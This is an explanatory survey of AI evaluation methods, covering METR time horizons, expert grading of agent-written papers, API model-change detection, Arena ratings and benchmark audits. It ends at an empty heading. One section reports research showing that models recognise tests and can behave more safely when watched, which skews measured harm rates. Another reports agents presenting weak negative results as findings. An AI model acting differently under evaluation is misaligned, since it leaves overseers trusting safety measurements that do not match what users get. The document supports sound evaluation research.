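*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures time horizons. METR has 228 software tasks, each with a program that scores the result. Engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable measurements, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. Models attempt the same tasks several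 times.

The researchers then fit a curve to each model's results. In the notation of METR (2026), it amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is three hours.

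Since a program scores the tasks, a time horizon depends on what that program can detect. Suppose that experts would accept only 60% of the solutions that pass, close to the adjusted figure from the maintainers' study, and that this share is the same for short and long tasks. The model with the 12-hour horizon would then need to pass 83% of the time for experts to accept half of its work. It passes that often on tasks of about 2.4 hours, so its horizon would fall by 80%. If experts accepted fewer than half of the passing solutions, the model would have no 50% horizon.

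This is only an illustration, because nobody has had maintainers review METR's whole task suite. But it shows that a modest disagreement about what counts as success can change a time horizon a great deal. The growth rate is less sensitive to such disagreement. If maintainers accepted the same share of passing solutions from every model and the curves were equally steep, every horizon would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. If the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments widened as models improved, horizons would grow more slowly, so the uncertain trend in the maintainers' study matters.

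### Running out of long tasks

Estimating a time horizon also requires tasks that the best models fail. According to METR (2026), most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for many of those were guesses.

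Adding tasks helps, but it also changes the results for models that METR has already measured. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) reports that they are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. METR also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's chance of success on them, although price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs. A model with a horizon of several hours on METR's suite therefore does not necessarily have a similar horizon on other work.

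### What the re-analyses changed

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between about two and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 20 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take three.

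So a model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both jumps are tenfold and look equally large on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks held back from the fitting, and the curves did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of that advantage came from old models, with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

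They also found that repeated attempts at a task provide less information than they seem to. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Running a model ten times on one task is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on more tasks.

A second re-analysis, ErnestScribbler's (2026) LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the times humans took to complete tasks. METR's calculation treats these times as exact, though some come from very few attempts. Including this uncertainty in the calculation widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time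 changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Neither re-analysis overturns the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge it. ErnestScribbler notes that the trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The times for those tasks would then be too short, and the error would grow with task difficulty instead of shifting every horizon equally. Testing this requires data that METR has not released.

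Both analyses also count an attempt as successful whenever the scoring program passed it. Nguyen and Fithian list questions that must be answered for a time horizon to be valid, starting with whether the tasks represent real work. They assume the tasks do, and study how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty. Better statistics can improve the estimate of how often models pass METR's tests, but finding out whether anyone could use what the models produce requires a different kind of evidence.

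### Tasks that need judgment

In November 2026, METR published an update called *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks. The update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

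One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation. METR's researchers, who are natural experts because they would use such evaluations, scored the results. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

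These results are hard to reconcile unless the bar for the rating was lower than usefulness, so that a design could be competent but not one that METR would want to run. In that case, the rating shows fast progress, while the verdict on usefulness shows none yet. Quoting only one result would give a misleading picture of how far models have progressed.

In another task, models acted as judges of philosophical arguments, which have no official answer, and did worse than people.

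Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Expert scoring is slow, so there are few data points, and a scale with steps like "borderline above the bar" has no equivalent of a doubling time.

Records of everyday work might provide more data. That same week, Newsroom America reports, OpenAI wrote that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier to do and to verify. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of the difference. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

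The size of these ratios depends on uncertain estimates and assumptions. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so it is not a METR measurement. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. This could greatly affect an 80% horizon, because even a perfect model would not have one if more than a fifth of tasks of every length were impossible. Real work does seem harder for models than benchmark scores indicate, but the factor of 100 is not a reliable measure of how much harder.

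### Two research questions and the people who had answered them

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI agent on work for which no automatic test exists. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It had $3,000 for calls to the model, separate funds for experiments, and full access to the web. For each question, a researcher who had co-written the original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

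The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. Both graders rejected the agent's paper. One gave it 2 out of 6, and the other gave it 1, the lowest possible score.

The agents did the engineering well, reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments, but their judgment was much worse. One agent studied how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets, gave up on them within ten hours, and then presented weak negative results as findings.

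A program could have caught some of the faults, such as papers over the nine-page limit. It would have had more trouble with the important ones, such as a conclusion that the experiments don't support even though they all ran correctly.

The agents also sent their drafts to model judges. One was a copy of the model that was given only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it named many of the same faults as the human experts, though it listed the serious ones among many minor ones. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the stricter judge may not have been distinguishing good papers from bad, since both papers were bad and a judge that rejected everything would have done just as well.

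Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But blind peer review also has flaws. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Scores of 1 and 2 are also far from the borderline, where bias would matter most. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all of the same failures appeared.

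### Ability, taste or instructions

When experts reject work that passes its tests, the reason may be that the model can't do better, that they have particular tastes, or that nobody told the model what the experts wanted. Each reason has a different remedy, so it matters how much each contributes to the rejections.

The maintainers' study allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap is due to taste. Adjusting for how often maintainers reject human code that had already been merged reduced the gap from 34.9 points to 24.2, so general strictness accounts for nearly a third of it. Some of the rest could also be taste, if maintainers dislike habits that are common in models' code and rare in people's. Verbose code might be an example, though it also takes longer to read, so disliking it isn't only a matter of taste.

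Instructions probably explain a good deal more. The agents in the maintainers' study had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim to have found a limit on what models can do. One sentence in the prompt might prevent faults like missing documentation, which was common in the August study.

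But instructions can't explain why models with the same agent setup wrote code of such different quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, though it was given no more detail about the projects' standards. Good contributors infer many of those standards from the existing code. A model that needs them spelled out is less useful to a maintainer, whether or not one calls that a lack of ability.

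For the research papers, a lack of ability is the most likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring, but one agent planned 42 hours and stopped after five. When the AI reviewers gave detailed criticism, the agents responded by adding caveats. They also got an extra day, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Better agent software might help, as many of the study's coauthors suspected. But these agents had the time, money and feedback that the coding agents lacked, and still did not produce acceptable work.

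For code, researchers could separate the causes by giving each agent the maintainer's comments and having a different maintainer review the revised version. If one round closed most of the gap, the original instructions were probably the cause. If the code still didn't solve the problem, the model probably lacked the ability. If the new maintainer raised unrelated objections about style, the cause was more likely taste. METR suggests a more practical study that would compare how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished change, including the rounds of review. That would show how much work the models save, even if the reason for each rejection were still disputed.

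## Observing deployed models from outside

The maintainers in METR's study could read all the code the models wrote but could not look inside the models. Outsiders reach Claude, GPT and most other leading models through an API (application programming interface), which takes a prompt from a customer's software and returns a response. With this black-box access, evaluators often can't be sure which system produced a response or whether customers will get the same system next month.

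### What the interface hides

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the same model again years later, as researchers do with Meta's Llama models. Without the weights, an evaluator can repeat a test only if the developer keeps the old version online. In 2023, according to the blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, OpenAI kept dated versions of its models available for only a few months, so other researchers soon could no longer check scores published for those versions.

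Because developers hide their training data, outsiders also can't easily rule out that a model was trained on the test. Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand*, a newsletter article from 2024, describes how this can happen by accident. Developers often train on text written by another model, and one such dataset contained word-for-word matches, up to 13 words long, with prompts from the RewardBench benchmark. People could find the overlap because they could search that dataset, but they can't search OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data.

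Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, list three incidents in 2025 in which Grok users on the social network X got a version with an altered system prompt, the instructions that the provider puts before every conversation. The company blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third. A benchmark run through the API could have missed all three, because the altered instructions were in the version on X. Developers also choose the prompts and settings for their own benchmark runs and don't always publish them, so their scores may come from a setup that customers never get.

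Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary, or nothing. A grader who sees only a correct conclusion can't tell whether the model worked it out or guessed. This mattered in the best-known study of how a commercial model changed over time.

### One name, two models

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are long obsolete, but the GPT-4 results still show how much a model can change while keeping the same name.

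| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answered opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answered multi-step questions correctly inside LangChain, a popular software framework | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
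| Wrote code that passed once the researchers removed any surrounding text | 52% | 70% |

The last two rows suggest that ChatGPT got better at writing code, even as news reports asked whether it was getting dumber. The June version's score fell by four fifths because it had started to put formatting marks around its programs, which made them display neatly on a web page but stopped them from running. With LangChain, formatting was a problem for the March version instead. LangChain required a fixed answer format that the March version often didn't follow, so it rejected some correct answers.

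The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that the paper measured changes in behavior, which developers adjust all the time, rather than changes in capability. It also objects that the paper's first version tested the models only on prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. In the blog's own test on 500 composite numbers without small factors, the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. The post interprets these results as evidence that both versions were guessing.

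The later version of the paper, which the table follows, uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's score still falls by 33 points. This doesn't settle the objection, because a crude rule could account for the March score. About two thirds of the composite numbers in the range end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called those composite and all other numbers prime would score about 84% on this mix, as the March version did. The paper's examples fit this rule, since the March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175 but missed that 4323 is divisible by 3. Always answering "composite" would score 50%, close to the June result. So GPT-4 may have lost little more than a rule about last digits.

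The blog post identified the guessing from the March version's written answers, which listed the factors to check and then gave a result without dividing by any of them. The June version's answers averaged four characters, so they contained no reasoning to inspect.

The changes could still cause harm. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June, regardless of what the model was capable of. An average score can also hide many changes in individual answers. GPT-4 changed 12.2% of its answers to the medical questions, while its score fell by only about four points. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

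Some of the change is also random. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey answers between the two versions, but running the June version twice changed 7% of them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a provider has switched models needs to separate random variation from the effect of a new version.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test that needs no answer key. The evaluator collects, say, ten responses to each of 25 prompts from each of two services. A program compares pairs of responses to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. If both services run the same model with the same settings, responses from different services should match about as often as responses from the same service. To see how large a gap between these match rates chance can produce, the program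 repeatedly shuffles the responses between the two sets and remeasures the gap. If the real gap is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, the services differ.

With ten responses per prompt, the test caught a typical deliberate change 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang had co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and adds that the company did not see the results before publication.)

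A difference between services does not necessarily mean that a provider is deceiving users or that quality has declined. Providers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save money, and this may do little damage. In the same audit, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in how well they wrote code.

Gao's method was cheap for one audit but not for constant monitoring. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues calculate that using it to check a model every hour for a year would cost $146 at GPT-4.1's prices, while their own method would cost 14 cents. Their method sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and reads the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary slightly between requests, but their averages shift when someone changes the model, even by a single small step of extra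 training.

Researchers checked 189 live services every hour for more than four months. At Fireworks, a company that hosts models, they found nine likely changes across 14 services, or about 2.2 per service per year. At Chutes, another host, the rate was 0.8. These figures include changes to software and hardware as well as to the models. The method works only if a service reveals the model's token probabilities. Just 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, revealed them.

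Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. At its least random setting, a model nearly always begins its reply to a given prompt with the same token. For some prompts, though, two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, and even a tiny change to the model can make one clearly more likely. Suppose a prompt used to produce "Yes" and "No" equally often. If the model hasn't changed, ten new replies have only about a 0.2% chance of all beginning with the same word, so that result would be strong evidence of a change. The researchers find such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get different replies. They tried the method on 131 services, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that read only the output.

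Faults that affect only some requests are harder to catch. The same paper mentions software bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If each request had a 16% chance of going wrong, a test of ten requests would have produced no bad replies 17% of the time. Even one or two bad replies among ten might have looked like ordinary variation.

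A dishonest provider could exploit this by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a way to detect this partial substitution, which leaves most responses unchanged but makes a few very different from the advertised model's. Honest providers also alter a model's output, through default system prompts and undocumented settings, but these changes tend to shift all the responses a little.

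The risk is greatest with resellers, who offer access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's test on three resellers. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers to math and science questions that differed statistically from the official service's. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution. With only 16 such comparisons, a method with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

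Resellers can evade tests of which model they are serving. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could recognize benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. A researcher who ran a benchmark through such a service would get an accurate score for a model that ordinary customers never used. To make their test questions harder to recognize, Zhu, Ye and colleagues avoid conspicuous patterns in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). They compare the answers with those of an authentic copy running on their own computers, so they can't test a model whose weights are secret.

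Anyone who grades open-ended work can use any of these methods to detect, for a few cents, that a model has changed since experts last graded its essays. Finding out whether the essays are now better or worse requires paying the experts to grade again.

### Turning crowd votes into ratings

Arena is a website where unpaid visitors grade language models. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. By June 2026 it had 82 million votes and 10 million visitors a month, according to the investment research site Sacra.

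Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors who have not all played each other. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A model with a 50-point lead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.125)), or about 57% of votes. A 100-point lead means 64%, and a 10-point lead only 51.4%.

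Between closely matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points. The rating of a model with 1,200 votes therefore has a standard error of about 10 points.

The formula gives each model one number, so it works best when the same model is better at everything. If A writes better code and B writes better letters, their ratings depend on how many visitors ask for each. The visitors are not a random sample of users. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that visitors lean toward software developers, and that a set of 33,000 conversations included dozens about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Visitors also vote on what they can see, which rewards style as well as substance.

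### Private tests and unequal access

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most thorough outside study of Arena. It covers two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which submits its models to Arena. They began the study because they thought one of Cohere's models was appearing too rarely.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants of a model on LMArena under false names and publishing only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room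 for. It said that it had helped Cohere itself test nine, and that larger companies submit more because they build more models.

Companies also differ in how much they learn from Arena, because a developer that runs its own API receives every prompt that visitors send to its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On a single day, one model from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34% of the votes, while the maximum for a model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

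LMArena also objects that open models account for 40.9% of the votes, not the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. The difference is mostly due to how "open" is defined. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only models whose developers release everything. Adding those with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

To test how much Arena data might help a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. With no Arena data, the model beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of the prompts in ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 taken from Arena. With 70% Arena data, it won on 49.9%. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

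The paper treats this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model had learned the test rather than the skill. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the experiment is not evidence about Arena ratings. A more charitable explanation is that a model trained on real people's questions may get better at answering such questions, which a multiple-choice test would not detect.

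### How much picking the best variant adds

Private testing can raise a published rating even if none of the variants is better than the others. Suppose a company submits ten equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten independent measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so publishing only the highest rating overstates the model's true rating by about 15 points on average. With 27 variants, the average overstatement is about 20 points.

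A model with a 15-point lead over another wins only 52% of votes between them, so users would hardly notice the difference, but it can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Cohere submitted two identical copies of one of its models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is no evidence of a difference in quality. Two copies measured this precisely would typically differ by about 12 points. But a company allowed to choose which score to publish would still choose the higher one.

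The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger figures from a simulation, but they are inconsistent. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while its main text reports about 50 for twenty. LMArena objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method in the example above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible.

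LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If the winning variant had 1,200 votes when the provider picked it, and LMArena combines these with 2,000 new ones, the 15-point bias shrinks to about 6. LMArena could remove the bias immediately by dropping the old votes. Instead, it promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the model's rating "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

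In practice the variants usually differ, so choosing the best one partly benefits users. If the variants' true ratings and the measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will appear about 22 points above average, and half of that lead will be luck. Cohere tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine models between them, but one comparison can't show how much of the gap was real.

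More votes do not solve every problem with private testing. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first reply ignored the effect on incentives. He also said the unpublished scores would have helped people see how good each company was at building useful models. Without those scores, outsiders cannot tell a company that had ten private failures and one success from a company that had only the success.

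### Llama 4 on Arena

In April 2025 Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick entered a popular leaderboard for AI models in second place. Users were puzzled, because models ranked below it seemed better to them. The likely reason, according to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", that users could not get.

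Here the rating could have been accurate and still have misled everyone who used it to choose a model. LMArena replied to Singh and colleagues that it has always published results only for publicly available models, a claim that is hard to reconcile with this case. Outsiders could not check directly, because they could not send prompts to the Arena version at will and compare its answers with the public version's, as Gao's test requires.

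In September 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations to model developers and other businesses, which gave it a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. Outsiders therefore have more reason to want the underlying data, although the sales do not show that the public ratings are biased.

### When the same question comes up again

Ratings also depend on how often each kind of question appears. If model A beats model B on 300 of 500 prompts, it has a 60% win rate and leads by about 70 rating points. Adding 250 copies of prompts that B wins reduces A's win rate to 40% (300 of 750) and puts it about 70 points behind, even though the models and the set of distinct questions are unchanged.

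In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) ranked 17 models on the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came first. They then added copies of prompts on which it did badly, and after 250 copies it had fallen well down the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its original first place means little, but the added copies still explain its fall. The researchers propose a different way to calculate ratings that ignores exact copies, and with this method Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even after they added 500.

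Repetition is common on the real site. In a sample of nearly 200,000 Arena prompts that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, Singh and colleagues found that about 20% were duplicates or close to it. Those visitors were presumably not trying to lower a particular model's rating, so the repetition probably affected ratings much less than in the experiment. It is also unclear whether removing duplicates would improve the ratings. If thousands of people ask for help with the same kind of email, a model that writes it well deserves credit for satisfying all of them. But a customer who wants a model for unusual legal questions learns little from how well it writes that email.

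The mix of prompts also changes over time. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% of the total between April 2023 and January 2025, so a model that left the site early keeps a rating based largely on the old mix. By Singh and colleagues' count, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Comparing a new model's rating with an old one's is therefore less reliable than one would expect from the number of votes.

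### Models that recognize tests

Even with the right version of a model and plenty of carefully chosen questions, an evaluator can predict what users will get only if the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. There is growing evidence that models can often distinguish tests from real use.

Leading models identified which conversation records came from tests at rates well above chance, according to a 2025 result cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are better at this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal processing of six models and found that all of them process test prompts and ordinary prompts differently, whether or not their answers mention it.

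It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes mixed results. Models that say they are being tested often behave more safely, and in some experiments researchers changed a model's behavior by changing its awareness of the test. But the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models, and a 2026 experiment on several open models found little or no effect. Developers' own reports are hard to compare because, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* points out, they measure different things.

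*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model seemed to recognize the test.

Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 5% of conversations that it treats as real and in 1% of those that it treats as tests. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, an evaluator will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. Users would get harmful advice in 5% of conversations, almost three times as often, assuming the model never treats their conversations as tests. To correct the measured rate, the evaluator would need to know how often the model recognizes tests and how much its behavior changes when it does. An outsider who can't see the model's reasoning has little chance of measuring either.

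Most of this research is about safety. It doesn't show that models write better essays or more careful reports when they recognize a test, though a benchmark with a distinctive format would make that possible. The most direct check would be to have the same experts grade answers from tests and from real conversations without knowing which is which. Developers have the records of most real conversations, so outsiders would need their help to run this check.

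## Audits and interviews: what is evaluated, and under what conditions

Researchers can also study the evaluations themselves. Some read hundreds of benchmarks or company reports and count what each one contains. Others ask testers how much time and access they get, or check whether a company changed anything after an outsider found a fault.

### What 445 benchmarks measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the newest from 2024. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. A small model, GPT-4o mini, screened out those that looked irrelevant, leaving 522. Then 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

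One expert read each article and recorded what quality the benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them, and what evidence the article gave for its claims.

| What the article or benchmark did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality it measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured that quality | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
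| Used a model judge for at least some scores | 17.1% |
| Compared results using error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used human ratings for at least some scores | 13.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. This isn't always the developers' fault, since "harmlessness", for example, has no settled definition. Even a contested definition still tells readers what the score is supposed to mean.

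The low figure for statistics matters more for anyone comparing models. A score of 80 out of 100 has a margin of error of about eight points either way under Miller's formula, and most of these articles gave readers no way to tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

Most of the benchmarks also avoided grading open-ended output. About 81% scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match, and 41% used no other method. At most 30% used a person or a model judge for any of their scores. Free response was the most common answer format, but a benchmark can use that format and still check only the final number.

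Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a version of kappa that assumes random graders would choose every option equally often. For a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing 76% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each reviewer was right about 86% of the time. Reviewers that accurate would report statistical tests in 14% of the articles even if none contained any.

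A statistical test is easier to spot than a contested definition, so the 16% is probably more accurate than this calculation suggests. But small percentages from this kind of review are rough. The review also leaves out benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 and the tests that companies run privately, which may be better or worse.

### What developers publish about social impact

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied what developers publish about their own models. They collected 186 reports released with new models and 248 sources from after release. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and developers that had tested both their own models and other companies' produced the other 20.

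The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A report that does not mention a topic gets 0. A statement like "We check for bias" gets 1, a score on a named bias benchmark gets 2, and an account detailed enough for readers to understand the test gets 3.

This table combines their quarterly averages for developers' release reports, with 17 models in 2022 and 47 in the first nine months of 2025.

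| Topic | 2022 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Working conditions of data and moderation workers | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Environmental reporting fell furthest, even though many developers had done it before and so knew how. Reporting on privacy and working conditions was near zero in 2025, but it had never been much higher.

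Reporting declined within individual companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its newest model in the study. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Some of the overall decline could also have come from a change in who was releasing models, because universities and nonprofits reported more about environmental costs. The decline wasn't steady, and the average score for reporting on bias rose to 1.1 in the last quarter, which covered 11 models.

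Outside evaluations scored 2.64 on average, compared with 0.77 for developers' own reports. The comparison is probably unfair to developers, because the researchers searched for outside work on each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. A source about bias was therefore almost certain to score well on bias, while a release report scored 0 on every topic it left out.

Outsiders can test a model for stereotypes without the company's help, but they can't find out how much electricity its training used or what its data workers earned. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned those workers, and outside sources rarely did either.

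Low scores on these topics don't show that a company tests little overall. Reuel and colleagues left out joint tests with groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because those tests cover other risks, such as biological weapons. Developers write much more about those risks, but their accounts are still uneven. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's reports on three models from spring 2025, and found that each included useful details that the other two left out.

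Reuel and colleagues scored how much developers disclosed, so a detailed account of a badly designed test could get a high score of 3.

### Why developers leave topics out

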